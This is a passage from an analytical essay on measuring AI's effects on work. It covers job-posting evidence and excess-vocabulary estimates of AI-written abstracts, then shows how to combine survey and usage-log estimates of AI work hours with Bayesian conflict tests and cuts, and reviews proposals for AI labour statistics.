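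Even if the estimated excess is correct, it doesn't show the cause. The study that produced the 1.5 million estimate lists higher interest rates and the unwinding of pandemic hiring as possible contributors, although its subtitle, according to the Burning Glass Institute, is "How AI is narrowing the first rung of office careers". The Burning Glass Institute's *Rough time for office workers* (2026) dates the job losses in finance, information and professional services from late 2022, when ChatGPT had only just appeared. AI can hardly have started a decline that began before firms were using it, though it could be prolonging it.

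Job advertisements provide better evidence because they let us compare industries that use AI heavily with the whole economy. In those industries, the entry-level share of postings in the year to June 2026 was 3 to 8 percent below its average since 2021, while in the whole economy it barely changed. But *White-collar opportunities drive job openings* (Irwin, 2026) reports that finance and professional services led a rise in openings in October 2026. Openings aren't hires, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite evidence that AI encourages employers to post jobs they don't much intend to fill.

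### An excess with a fingerprint

Researchers can sometimes link an excess to its cause. *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* (Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues, 2025) looked for AI-written text in more than 15 million biomedical abstracts. It projected each word's 2024 frequency from its frequency in 2021 and 2022, then looked for words that appeared far more often than projected. "Delves" was one of the most extreme examples.

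Let q be the expected share of abstracts with at least one such word, p the observed share, r the share among abstracts that authors wrote with AI, and f the share of abstracts written with AI. Then

p = (1 − f) × q + f × r, so p − q = f × (r − q)

The share of abstracts written with AI's help can be estimated from words that AI overuses. Let p be the share of all abstracts that contain at least one of these words, q the share expected without AI, and r the share among abstracts written with AI's help. The share written with AI's help, f, is then (p − q) ÷ (r − q). Since r − q can't exceed 1, f is at least p − q. With invented numbers, if q is 10 percent and p is 22 percent, AI helped with at least 12 percent of abstracts. If r is 70 percent, f is 12 ÷ 60, or 20 percent. Kobak and colleagues found that AI helped write at least 13.5 percent of the biomedical abstracts published in 2024.

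The evidence that AI caused the change is much stronger for the excess words than for the missing jobs. During the pandemic, the excess words were mostly about the subject, like the name of the virus. In 2024 they were mostly style words, which rose across unrelated fields at the same time, and anyone can check that chatbots use them unusually often. High interest rates could explain missing jobs, but not why cardiologists started writing "delves". The estimate doesn't measure how much of each abstract AI wrote, though, and it will become harder to repeat. Authors will delete words they know are signs of AI use, which lowers the excess, while people who read a lot of AI prose may pick up its vocabulary, which raises it.

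## One model for all the sources, and what to do when they conflict

Any productivity estimate built up from tasks depends on how much work involves AI. Surveys and usage logs both provide evidence about this, but neither measures it well, so it is a good test case for a joint model. The model estimates the share of all hours worked by Americans aged 18 to 64 in which they use generative AI. The estimate is for summer 2025, when OpenAI confirmed a count of American ChatGPT messages.

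### Asking workers how long they used it

The first route uses the Real-Time Population Survey. The St. Louis Fed's FRED Blog post *Does generative AI save time at work?* reports that workers used generative AI in 6.3 percent of work hours in the second quarter of 2026, up from 4.1 percent in late 2024. The figure for August 2025 was 5.7 percent, according to a summary of the Fed study by AI CERTs, a certification company.

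In *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Work Hours Assisted*, Bick, Blandin and Deming (2026) estimate hours of AI use from ranges that workers report, rather than from reported percentages. People who used AI for their job last week say whether they did so on one workday, several or all of them, and then how long they actively used it on those days: under 15 minutes, 15 minutes to an hour, one to four hours, or more than four. The economists work out the lowest and highest number of hours that fit the answers and take the midpoint.

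Someone who works five eight-hour days and ticks "every workday" and "one to four hours" used AI for between 5 and 20 hours, or 12.5 to 50 percent of the week. The midpoint is 12.5 hours, or 31 percent. In both middle brackets the top is four times the bottom, so the true time lies between 0.4 and 1.6 times the midpoint. If every user were at the top of the bracket, the national figure would be 9.1 percent instead of 5.7.

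Other surveys suggest that 5.7 percent could be too high. The Washington Times (2026) reports that the Federal Reserve's household survey of October 2025 found one in four workers using generative AI on the job. The Real-Time Population Survey put the share at 41 percent late that year. Scaling 5.7 percent down by 25/41 gives about 3.5 percent. This probably overcorrects, since the people whom one survey would count as users and the other would not are likely to be light users. Bick and colleagues regard their own adoption figures as a lower bound, because people may not notice AI built into other software.

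A reasonable range for the survey route is therefore 3.6 to 9.1 percent, which is the central estimate of 5.7 percent divided and multiplied by 1.6, a factor chosen by judgement. Sampling error hardly matters for the national figure, but it makes the estimates for individual industries unreliable. In administrative, support and waste services, for example, the survey's estimate rose from 1.6 percent of hours at the end of 2025 to 8.2 percent two quarters later.

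### Counting messages

The second route starts from a provider's logs:

share of work hours = (US messages per week × share about work × minutes per message ÷ 60) ÷ (US work hours per week × provider's share of AI use at work)

ChatGPT users sent 2.5 billion prompts a day in July 2025, 330 million of them in the United States, according to BGR's *ChatGPT Gets Over 2.5 Billion Prompts Every Day*. The American share is 13 percent, or 2.31 billion messages a week. By mid-2025, more than 70 percent of messages on consumer accounts were unrelated to work, so the calculation uses 27 percent as the work-related share.

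| Input | Value | Basis | Could be off by a factor of (assumed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| US ChatGPT messages per week | 2.31 billion | Published, July 2025 | 1.1 |
| Share about work | 27% | Published, consumer accounts, mid-2025 | 1.3 |
| ChatGPT's share of AI use at work | 67% | Assumed equal to its share of traffic to the main AI platforms | 1.5 |
| US work hours per week | 5.55 billion | Assumed: 150 million workers × 37 hours | 1.05 |
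| Minutes per message | Unknown | No published measurement | – |

Putting in everything except the last row gives

share of work hours = 0.28 percent × minutes per message

The 27 percent work share is uncertain. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) covers only accounts that individuals manage, so it leaves out company accounts. It also excludes Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, and OpenAI warns that the data probably underrepresent business use. If the 330 million prompts include messages from company accounts, the true work share is above 27 percent.

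Borrowing a missing input from a different provider can also distort the result. *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025) puts the American share of Claude use at 21.6 percent in August 2025. Using that share for ChatGPT would raise the result by more than 60 percent, only because Claude's customers live in different places.

Extending this method to 2026 would take too much guesswork to be worthwhile. Axios' *More personal ChatGPT use could boost ads* (2026) reports that the work share of consumer messages fell steadily until the end of 2025, and OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) describes the balance in the next quarter as in line with past trends. Meanwhile, the number of users rose. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) mentions more than 1 billion people, and Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users*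 (2026) describes a weekly count of 1.2 billion that can include the same person several times. OpenAI's regional data only rank countries by messages per person, so they don't provide a quantity to multiply by 37 hours.

### Why the two routes can't disagree yet

The survey gives 5.7 percent, and the logs give 0.28 percent for each minute a message takes. A model fitted to both, with no outside information on the minutes, will return 5.7 percent and 20 minutes per message, with a perfect fit.

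The model would fit equally well whatever the survey had found. A survey result of 1 percent would have implied 3.6 minutes per message, and a result of 10 percent would have implied 36. Two equations with two unknowns always have a solution here, so the agreement is not evidence that either source is right. The logs only convert the survey's answer into minutes per message, so they don't narrow the range for work hours.

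Using the same source twice is easy to miss when somebody else has done the calculation. An analyst who tries a few values for the minutes, settles on 20 because it matches the survey, and then reports that surveys and usage logs "independently" put AI in about 5.6 percent of work hours has used the survey twice. This also happens with less obvious factors, such as the detection rate in estimates of chip smuggling. Readers should always ask which input the analyst was free to choose, and whether the analyst chose it before or after seeing the other estimate.

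Common sense puts some limits on the missing factor. If 35 percent of workers used AI in a given week, the two sources imply that each of them sent about 18 work messages across all chatbots and spent six hours on them, or 20 minutes per message. That is a long time to type a question and read the reply. It is more plausible for a programmer who pastes in an answer, spends 15 minutes making it work, and would report in a survey that they were using AI the whole time.

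### What a stopwatch would add

A real test requires someone to measure the minutes without using either source. A provider could estimate them from message arrival times, or a research firm could record the screens of a few thousand volunteers at work. Either one would have to decide whether the 15 minutes spent on the pasted code count.

Suppose such a study finds 4 minutes per message, with a 95 percent range from 2 to 8. These numbers are invented, and everything that follows from them is an illustration. The log route now has an answer of its own:

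0.28 × 4 = 1.1 percent of work hours

Its errors multiply, so they have to be combined on a logarithmic scale. With f for the factor by which each input could be off,

overall factor = exp(√(sum of (ln f)²)) = 2.3

when the factors are 1.1, 1.3, 1.5, 1.05 and 2. That gives a range from 0.5 to 2.6 percent, which doesn't overlap with the survey's 3.6 to 9.1.

The result depends mostly on the stopwatch:

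| Minutes per message | Share of work hours from the logs |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3% |
| 2 | 0.6% |
| 4 | 1.1% |
| 8 | 2.2% |
| 20 | 5.6% |

Once the two routes can give different estimates, they do. This is progress, because the analyst now knows that at least one input is wrong by more than its stated margin.

### Predicting each source from the others

Presanis, Ohlssen and colleagues (2013), in *Conflict Diagnostics in Directed Acyclic Graphs*, turned this kind of comparison into a general procedure for models with many sources. The analyst picks an unknown that two groups of evidence both inform and splits it into two copies, one for each group. Each group then estimates its own copy without seeing the other's data. If the sources are compatible, the difference between the two copies should be close to zero. The test is

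conflict p-value = 2 × the smaller of (probability that copy A is larger, probability that copy B is larger)

In the example, the survey's copy of the share of work hours is centred on 5.7 percent and the logs' copy on 1.1 percent. Their ratio is 5.1, which is a difference of 1.62 in logarithms. The standard error of that difference is 0.50, so the two copies are 3.3 standard errors apart. If both sources were sound, a gap this large would occur about once in a thousand tries (a p-value of about 0.001).

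The same test can be done in the units of the data. If the figures of 5.7 percent and 4 minutes were both right, Americans would have sent ChatGPT 11.7 billion messages a week, two-thirds of the world's total, but they sent 2.3 billion. A prediction in these units is often more useful than a p-value, because someone who knows the data can see at once what is wrong with it.

The test can't identify which source is wrong. De Angelis and colleagues describe conflict as a property of a network of evidence, not of any one source in it. Here at least three explanations would resolve the conflict. People may overstate how long they use AI. The stopwatch study may have counted only typing and reading, while workers count the whole job. Or ChatGPT's share of AI use at work may be much smaller than its share of web traffic, since Microsoft's Copilot and Google's Gemini come with office software that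 many employers already pay for. Halving that share to a third doubles the log estimate to 2.2 percent. The gap then shrinks to 1.9 standard errors and the p-value rises to 0.06, which few people would call a conflict.

I would expect some of each, though the third repair needs the least special pleading.

With more sources, leaving out one at a time and predicting it from the rest can at least identify the odd one out. For example, three surveys measure the share of US workers who use AI. Gallup asked 23,717 American employees in February 2026, and 28 percent used it daily or weekly, according to Tom's Hardware's *Half of all US employees now use artificial intelligence at work*. The Fed's household survey found 25 percent using generative AI on the job at all. The Real-Time Population Survey found 39.2 percent using it in the past week in the second quarter of 2026. Either of the first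 two figures predicts the other tolerably well, but together they give a prediction well below the third. Some of that gap is a few months' growth, but sampling error with this many people is only about a percentage point.

That is a reason to suspect the Real-Time Population Survey, but it doesn't prove that the survey is wrong. Bick and colleagues point out that its figure for ChatGPT use in 2024 closely matched the figure from a survey that recruited people by randomly sampling addresses. Two surveys can also agree because they share a flaw, such as a question that makes people think of formal AI projects and forget their own chatbot use.

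Testing 50 quantities at the 5 percent level will produce two or three conflicts on average, even if nothing is wrong. It makes sense to start with the widest gaps and look for a cause that someone could confirm, such as a changed survey question or a product missing from the data.

### Why averaging makes it worse

An analyst who ignores the conflict and fits all the sources together gets an estimate of 3.9 percent, with a range from 2.6 to 5.9. That range is a factor of 1.5 either way, compared with 1.6 for the survey alone and 2.3 for the logs alone, so the combined estimate looks more certain than either source's even though the two contradict each other.

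The pooled range is narrow because the width of a precision-weighted average depends only on the widths of the estimates that go into it, not on how far apart they are. It would have been just as narrow if the survey and the logs had differed by a factor of 50.

The joint model also changes the inputs. To raise the estimate from the logs to 3.9 percent, it adjusts the uncertain factors, changing the least certain ones most. The minutes per message rise from 4 to 9, which is outside the stopwatch study's range of 2 to 8, and ChatGPT's share of AI use at work falls from 67 to 50 percent. Anyone who later used the 9 minutes to convert another message count into hours would not know that the only study to time it found 4.

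### Cutting the feedback

Statisticians call this feedback, and sometimes they want to stop it. *Cuts in Bayesian Graphical Models* (Plummer, 2015) gives an example that combines surveys from 13 countries, which tested women for the types of human papillomavirus that cause cervical cancer, with counts of cases from cancer registries. The aim was to estimate how strongly the cancer rate rises with the infection rate. The surveys measure infection directly, but the equation that links infection to cancer is crude. It leaves out differences between countries in screening and in how long ago the virus arrived.

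In a full Bayesian model, the cancer data also help to estimate infection. If a country has more cancer than the equation predicts, the model can fit the excess by moving its estimate of that country's infection rate away from what the survey found, even though the survey data are good and the equation is crude.

The remedy is a cut, which lets information flow one way only. Let φ be the well-measured quantity with its own data Z, and let θ be the remaining unknowns, with data Y. Then

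full model: p(φ | Z, Y) × p(θ | φ, Y)

with a cut: p(φ | Z) × p(θ | φ, Y)

The only change is that Y no longer appears in the first term. In practice the analyst draws many values of φ from the surveys alone, estimates θ separately for each, and collects the results. The uncertainty in φ still carries over to θ, but the cancer data don't affect the estimate of φ. Plummer's main warning was that the algorithm behind the built-in cut function in OpenBUGS, a popular program, doesn't converge to a well-defined answer. The slower method of repeated draws does converge to one.

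To apply a cut to the estimate of work hours, the analyst has to choose which measurement to protect. If the analyst protects the survey, the share of hours stays at 5.7 percent, and the analyst uses the logs only to calculate the minutes per message that this share implies. If the analyst protects the stopwatch measurement, the time stays at 4 minutes per message, and the logs give a share of 1.1 percent.

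| Treatment | Share of work hours (95% range) | Minutes per message |
|---|---|---|
| Survey protected | 5.7% (3.6–9.1) | 20 |
| Stopwatch and logs only | 1.1% (0.5–2.6) | 4 |
| Everything pooled | 3.9% (2.6–5.9) | 9 |

If the equation the analyst distrusts is sound, cutting discards information and makes the ranges wider than they need to be. Cutting also hides conflict, because a source that can't influence the others can't visibly conflict with them. The analyst should therefore run the conflict test before cutting.

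An analyst can also give a source partial weight. De Angelis and colleagues mention power priors, a method from clinical trials in which the analyst raises a source's likelihood to a power between 0 and 1. A power of 0.25 makes the source count as if it had a quarter of its data. Giving the log route a quarter of its weight moves the pooled estimate from 3.9 to 5.1 percent. Someone has to choose the power, usually on expert advice, and estimating it from the data remains controversial.

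Publishing the whole table is sensible, with a sentence on which inputs the pooled model changed and by how much. A reader who needs one range for summer 2025 could use 2 to 6 percent. The lower end is the log route with ChatGPT's share of work use halved, and the upper end is the survey's own figure. This range isn't a 95 percent interval, and its lower end relies on a figure of 4 minutes that no stopwatch study has tested. If such a study found 8 minutes, the lower end would rise to 4.5 percent and little disagreement would remain between the two estimates.

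### Counting the same evidence twice

The opposite mistake is to treat one source as several. The 5.7 percent from AI CERTs and the 6.3 percent from FRED Blog come from the same survey in different quarters. QOSHE's column *AI's productivity is finally hitting the real economy* (2026) relies on it too. If an analyst collected three such figures for the same quarter and averaged them as if they were independent, the range around 5.7 percent would shrink from 3.6–9.1 to 4.3–7.5, even though the extra figures added no information.

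Copies like these are easy to catch, but shared inputs are harder because the estimates look different. A third route could start from Claude's messages instead of ChatGPT's and use Claude's own work share, American share and share of use. The analyst would still have to use the same 4 minutes per message, so if that figure is wrong, the Claude and ChatGPT estimates are both wrong in the same direction.

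For two estimates of equal variance σ², with correlation r between their errors,

variance of their average = σ² × (1 + r) ÷ 2

Averaging two equally uncertain estimates halves the variance if their correlation r is 0, and the gain shrinks to nothing as r approaches 1. In the log route, about two-thirds of the variance comes from the minutes per message, so two estimates that share that figure have a correlation of roughly 0.67. Averaging them narrows the uncertainty only from a factor of 2.3 to 2.2, though an analyst who assumed independence would report 1.8. Adding ten more providers would not help much, because the stopwatch measurement of minutes per message would still leave an uncertainty of a factor of 2.

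The fix is simple in a joint model. The minutes per message should appear once, as a single unknown that both equations use:

ln(ChatGPT route) = ln(ChatGPT's other inputs) + ln(minutes)

ln(Claude route) = ln(Claude's other inputs) + ln(minutes)

The model then works out for itself how much the second route adds. This requires the analyst to trace every estimate back to its raw inputs, which is tedious, and published estimates often don't list them. (Work messages may also take longer on Claude than on ChatGPT, in which case the two need separate but related unknowns.)

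Sources can also have researchers in common. The economist David Deming co-authored both the Real-Time Population Survey's AI figures and OpenAI's published usage data. The two datasets may therefore reflect similar ideas about what counts as using AI for work, which no correlation coefficient will detect. This doesn't mean that the datasets overlap, and their results on tasks clearly differ.

The same evidence can also enter twice within one dataset. Valle, Clark and Zhao (2011), in *Enhanced Understanding of Infectious Diseases by Fusing Multiple Datasets*, studied malaria among 486 settlers in the Brazilian Amazon. Their clinic records covered 1,694 tests, including repeats taken within days by people hoping for a different result or for the fever to pass. They kept only the first test from each series of repeats, because a second test of the same infection adds little information. Repeated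 attempts at one prompt inflate an AI company's logs in the same way.

### How India's HIV estimate halved

In 2006 UNAIDS, the United Nations programme on HIV and AIDS, estimated that 5.7 million people in India had HIV, more than in any other country, with a range of 3.4 to 9.4 million. In July 2007 India's National AIDS Control Organisation, UNAIDS and the World Health Organization lowered the estimate to 2.5 million, with a range of 2.0 to 3.1 million, which is entirely below the earlier range. The estimated share of adults with HIV fell from about 0.9 percent to 0.36 percent.

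The estimate fell by half in a year because the data changed, not because the epidemic shrank. For the old estimate, a network of hospitals tested blood every year from pregnant women and from patients with sexually transmitted infections, and statisticians extrapolated from these groups to all adults. The National Family Health Survey of 2005–06 went to people's homes instead, tested more than 100,000 men and women aged 15 to 49, and found HIV in 0.28 percent of them.

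Dandona and colleagues (2006) had already found the problem in Guntur, a district in the south-eastern state of Andhra Pradesh. They tested a sample of the district's population for HIV and found that the official method gave about two and a half times as many infections as their own. The clinics in the official network were mostly large public hospitals. Private doctors tended to send patients there when they suspected HIV, and poorer people, who were more often infected, used them more than others did. Pregnant women at those hospitals were therefore a biased sample of pregnant women, and even less representative of adults in general.

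This is the same selection bias that affects usage logs. The Guntur study settled the matter by explaining how infected people ended up in the sample. Without that explanation, the officials would have had no good reason to prefer either of the two conflicting sources. Epoch AI still has this problem with the figures for Anthropic's power capacity and cloud bill.

The statisticians kept using the clinic data because clinics report annually, while a household survey is expensive and happens every few years. They used the survey to set the level of infections and the clinics to follow the changes. They recalculated earlier years by the new method so that nobody would mistake the correction for a collapse in infections. They had also added several hundred clinics to the network.

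The correction needed assumptions of its own:

- **The survey had to be right about the people it reached.** Some refused the blood test or were away from home. If they were infected more often than those who took part, 0.28 percent is too low.
- **Somebody had to add the people it missed.** Household surveys find few sex workers, drug users or men who will admit to sex with men. Separate estimates for such groups explain much of the step from 0.28 to 0.36 percent, so nearly a quarter of the final figure doesn't come from the household survey.
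- **The ratio of clinic to household infection had to stay put.** The Dutch whooping cough study made the same kind of assumption. If private doctors had begun to treat HIV patients themselves, fewer would have gone to public hospitals, and the corrected series would have shown a decline that wasn't real.

Merging two datasets without modeling their biases can give badly wrong estimates, as Valle and colleagues found for malaria. They combined clinic records, in which about 94 percent of people had symptoms when tested, with surveys that tested everybody. In simulations where the true infection rate was known, ordinary regressions on the merged data greatly overestimated it and gave uncertainty ranges that were too narrow, even with a term for differences between the datasets. A model that included how likely people with and without symptoms were to be tested estimated the rate correctly.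 It also did better than the same model fitted only to the most accurate of the survey tests, so the biased clinic data still improved the estimates.

Scaling an AI provider's logs to match the Real-Time Population Survey would repeat the Indian correction with a much weaker benchmark. India's officials could trust their survey because it tested blood in a random sample of homes, but the Real-Time Population Survey relies on what an online panel remembers about the previous week. It would be better to start by recording the actual AI use of a few hundred randomly chosen workers for a week, with their consent. This would also show how many minutes they spend per message.

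## Who holds the data and what a standing system would need

No single organisation can easily time the chatbot messages of a random sample of workers. Statistical agencies can draw the sample but are not allowed to release individual answers. AI companies have the message logs, and in the United States they choose whether to share them. The gap in the estimate of work hours is therefore partly institutional, as are many of the other gaps.

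### What each side has and lacks

Goldschlag points out that a company can stop publishing usage statistics at any time, for instance if it no longer finds the work profitable. It can also change its method or leave out an awkward comparison. An AI company gains from figures that show workers relying on its product, but has much less reason to publish figures that show the product replacing them.

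*The Epidemiology of Artificial Intelligence* (Parikh, McCormick and colleagues, 2026) compares relying on usage logs to studying the effects of smoking with data only on people who buy cigarettes. In the representative US survey it uses, 73 percent of adults without a high school diploma rarely or never use AI, compared with 41 percent of those with a bachelor's degree.

Companies that buy AI are also reluctant to share data. At a working session of the AEA Committee on Economic Statistics in January 2025, economists explained that company boards usually decide whether to share it. Boards want firm assurances that the company will stay anonymous and that its data and intellectual property will be secure. They also worry that a study might contradict the company's financial reports, and some pull out at the last stage. The committee's summary adds that research will understate job losses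 if firms that cut jobs after adopting AI rarely share data.

Government surveys have representative samples but ask little about AI. Acting Labor Secretary Keith Sonderling said "The government doesn't have the data," according to HR Brew's *DOL to tap Big Tech and others for AI workplace data*. The main official count of jobs by occupation combines three years of data, so it can show changes only over three-year periods. It also doesn't record why jobs changed, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Role of Employer Reports in Understanding Labor Markets*.

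The agencies also have fewer people to do the work. Budget tables from the Bureau of Labor Statistics show its staff falling from 2,019 to 1,773 between the 2025 and 2026 fiscal years, a 12 percent drop, on a budget of a little over $700 million in both years. The bureau says its monthly household survey has the same sample of 60,000 eligible households as in 1981, although the population has grown by 61 percent. The decline in response rates makes national percentages less precise, but population growth alone doesn't, because precision depends on how many people answer.

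Incident databases, which rely on the press, have neither a sample nor a legal right to information.

### Proposals for fixing it

Under Makridis and Brynjolfsson's Brookings plan, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency for technical standards, would first define how AI companies measure and report tokens. An interagency task force would then run the plan's proposed index of AI use and help the statistical agencies build AI into their regular figures. Makridis and Brynjolfsson cite the national greenhouse gas inventory as a precedent. A token standard could remove one cause of drift by settling whether reused text counts as new tokens, but it wouldn't show who the users are.

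Goldschlag's eleven recommendations mostly extend surveys and records that already exist. These matter most for combining sources:

| Recommendation | What it would add | What stands in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Ask about AI every year in the Annual Business Survey | A regular series from a very large sample | Processing takes up to two years |
| Add AI questions to the monthly household survey | AI use at work and at home, from an official sample | Too few respondents for small groups |
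| Add occupations to the Quarterly Workforce Indicators | Hires and departures by occupation, from millions of records | Job titles are on tax returns, or states must collect them, as Washington state does |
| Link firms' survey answers to their employees' records | Hiring at firms that use AI compared with other firms | Legal approval and matching |
| Match AI companies' business customers to agency records | The same comparison, based on purchases | The companies must agree |
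| Use one method to turn logs into tasks | Comparable figures from different providers | Providers seldom know a customer's industry |

The links are the most valuable part because they would show which firms use AI. Economists now have to use occupational exposure scores to guess which workers it affects. Goldschlag also suggests asking employers how many hires and layoffs were due to AI, but expects the answers to become less useful as firms lose track of what AI changed.

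Industry codes would make some of these links hard to use. The current US industry list has only one code that mentions AI, and the occupation list has none, according to the AEA committee. The agencies expect to finish revising the industry codes in 2027 and the occupation codes in 2028.

### What had happened by December 2026

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 told the Labor Department to set up an AI Workforce Research Hub with the main statistical agencies. FedScoop's *Labor Department nears launch of AI workforce hub* (2026) reported in April that the hub would open in "the coming months". In August, the department said it had agreements with OpenAI, Google, Meta, Amazon and others to share data, according to Axios' *Labor Department taps tech giants for AI jobs data* (2026). The department's *AI Workforce Hub* page lists 41 founding partners that have pledged data,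 but still describes the hub in the future tense. Neither Anthropic nor ADP is on the list, although Stanford combined their records to reach its finding about young workers.

The most definite new official source is a set of AI questions in the American Time Use Survey, which asks people to list everything they did in a day. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) took comments on the questions until 8 September. The bureau plans to ask them for two years from January 2027, but in July it still needed clearance from the White House budget office, according to FedScoop's *Labor seeks public feedback ahead of nationwide AI survey launch* (2026).

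Congress has mostly introduced bills. The AI Workforce PREPARE Act would put the hub into law, encourage companies to share data voluntarily and make employers disclose whether AI was a factor in a mass layoff. It was still a bill when a Senate subcommittee discussed it in July 2026, as Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better data on AI's workforce impacts* (2026) reports. Another bill, the AI DATA Act, would require quarterly AI questions in the Census Bureau's fortnightly business survey for ten years, according to Senator Kelly's office (2026). The survey already asks about AI. The bill would prevent officials from dropping the questions, but they could still reword them.

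The National Science Foundation offered up to $224 million for a programme it runs with the Department of Labor, which pays for AI tools and training but not statistics. In December, a task force organised by Nvidia and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a policy group, included labour data among its 19 recommendations and wanted them all carried out within 12 to 24 months, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. AI Task Force Urges Action* (2026).

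The European Union has more relevant laws. The AI Act requires providers to report serious incidents, but not how much people use their models. The Digital Services Act requires online platforms and search engines to publish their average monthly users in the EU at least every six months, but not what those users do. A 2024 change to the EU's statistics law also lets statistical offices request data from private companies, which could in principle include usage totals.

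### Three institutions from disease surveillance

Health authorities combine three arrangements, and each has a possible counterpart for AI:

| Arrangement | How it works for disease | AI counterpart | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notifiable conditions | Doctors and laboratories must report every case | Compulsory reports of serious incidents or AI-related layoffs | Legal risk for the company that reports |
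| Sentinel clinics | A small network reports in detail on its own patients | A panel of employers sharing AI use and hiring data | Trade secrets, and firms that could be recognised |
| Standing random surveys | Officials test or question a random sample regularly | AI questions in household and business surveys | Respondents' time, and public money |

Notification works best when a laboratory test can confirm a case, and no test shows that AI caused a layoff. Under the PREPARE Act, an employer that wanted to look modern could blame AI for cuts it would have made anyway, while one that feared bad publicity could blame the economy. Even if every employer filed the form, statisticians would not know what share of AI-caused layoffs was reported as such, and that share would change over time. Companies would also object to the legal risk, as they do with incident reports.

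Protecting privacy can also make it harder to count people accurately, as American HIV reporting showed. Some states reported infections under codes because they feared that registering names would discourage testing. But codes made it hard to tell when two reports concerned the same person. The CDC left those states out of its national figures, and in 2005 it recommended reporting by name, which every state was doing by 2008. AI providers' user totals have the same problem, because nobody can remove the duplicates between products.

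Estimates from sentinel clinics depend on which practices are in the network. Health officials try to recruit practices whose patients resemble the population, and they know how many patients each practice has. An employer panel could do the same, because payrolls give the number of workers at each employer. The hub's 41 partners are not such a panel, because they volunteered and most of them sell software, recruitment or training.

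Firms can also leave a panel. Suppose 100 firms of equal size join, and 20 of them cut employment by 10 percent after adopting AI while the others keep theirs the same. The average fall is 2 percent. If half of the firms that made cuts withdraw, the average fall among those remaining is 1.1 percent, so the panel understates the effect by almost half. A contract that bound members for several years would help, but fewer boards would sign it.

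Random surveys give the most trustworthy totals, but governments find them easy to cut. In March 2022, England ended REACT, the survey that made its biased COVID-19 testing data usable. For AI, the Foundation for American Innovation's *Improving Federal Survey Data Collection on AI's Workforce Impacts* proposes adding three monthly questions to the household survey. The added burden is small, but any addition lengthens the survey when people are already less willing to answer.

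The time-use survey may not show how many minutes people spend with AI. Its diaries normally record paid work as one block without listing tasks, so a four-hour block that included one chatbot question could look like four hours of work with AI. The survey is also slow. The bureau usually publishes a year's results the following summer, so the first full year of AI data would come out in mid-2028.

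If only one of the three could be funded properly, the random survey would be the best choice, because it would also show how large the errors were in the employer panel and the providers' logs. India used a random survey to correct its clinic figures for HIV.

### What protecting the data does to the estimates

Makridis and Brynjolfsson want providers to aggregate their data by industry and region before sharing it. That protects customers, but totals don't show which firms are behind them. With invented numbers, suppose providers report that 30 percent of an industry's firms buy AI, and a survey finds that 20 percent of its firms cut jobs. The share of firms that did both could be anything from 0 to 20 percent:

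| Firms that buy AI and cut jobs | Share of AI buyers that cut jobs | Share of other firms that cut jobs |
|---|---|---|
| 0% of all firms | 0% | 29% |
| 6% | 20% | 20% |
| 20% | 67% | 0% |

The same two totals could arise whether AI buyers cut no jobs or made all the cuts. Splitting the totals by state and firm size would narrow the possibilities, but agencies withhold figures for small groups to keep firms from being identified. About 28 percent of the state-level figures in the Census Bureau's fortnightly survey are missing for this reason, according to Goldschlag.

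Agencies can instead add random noise to each figure. A common method, at a fairly strict privacy setting, adds noise with a standard deviation of about 14 to a count of people. This hardly affects a count of 10,000 but makes a count of 20 useless. Privacy losses add up when the same people appear in repeated releases. Under the simplest accounting, a weekly index that gave the same yearly protection as one annual figure would need 52 times as much noise in each release, a standard deviation of about 735. More refined accounting reduces this, but an index published more often still has to be less precise.

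Linking records inside a secure facility avoids the problem in the table, because researchers can see which firms did both. The United States already has Federal Statistical Research Data Centers, where approved researchers work with confidential business records. The AEA committee discussed a similar centre for data that companies supply, so that several teams could study the same firm. But links are imperfect. Let m be the share of firms matched to the wrong record at random, and q the share of firms recorded as not using AI that really do use it, perhaps through a rival provider or employees' own accounts. Then

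measured difference = true difference × (1 − m) × (1 − q)

If hiring grew 5 percentage points more slowly at firms that use AI, the linked data would show a difference of only 3.6 points with 10 percent of matches wrong and 20 percent of supposed non-users using AI. Checking a small sample of firms by hand would help estimate both error rates, which could then enter a joint model as bias parameters.

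Before results leave a secure facility, officials check them for anything that could identify a firm, so results for small groups may still be removed. Outsiders also can't rerun the analysis without applying for access, which makes mistakes harder to find.

None of these arrangements would cover everyone whom AI affects. Parikh and colleagues point out that an AI system may decide a person's insurance claim, or how long they wait in an emergency department, even if they have never used a chatbot. These people don't appear in any provider's logs, and they may not know enough to answer survey questions about it. Measuring such effects would require records from the insurer or the hospital.
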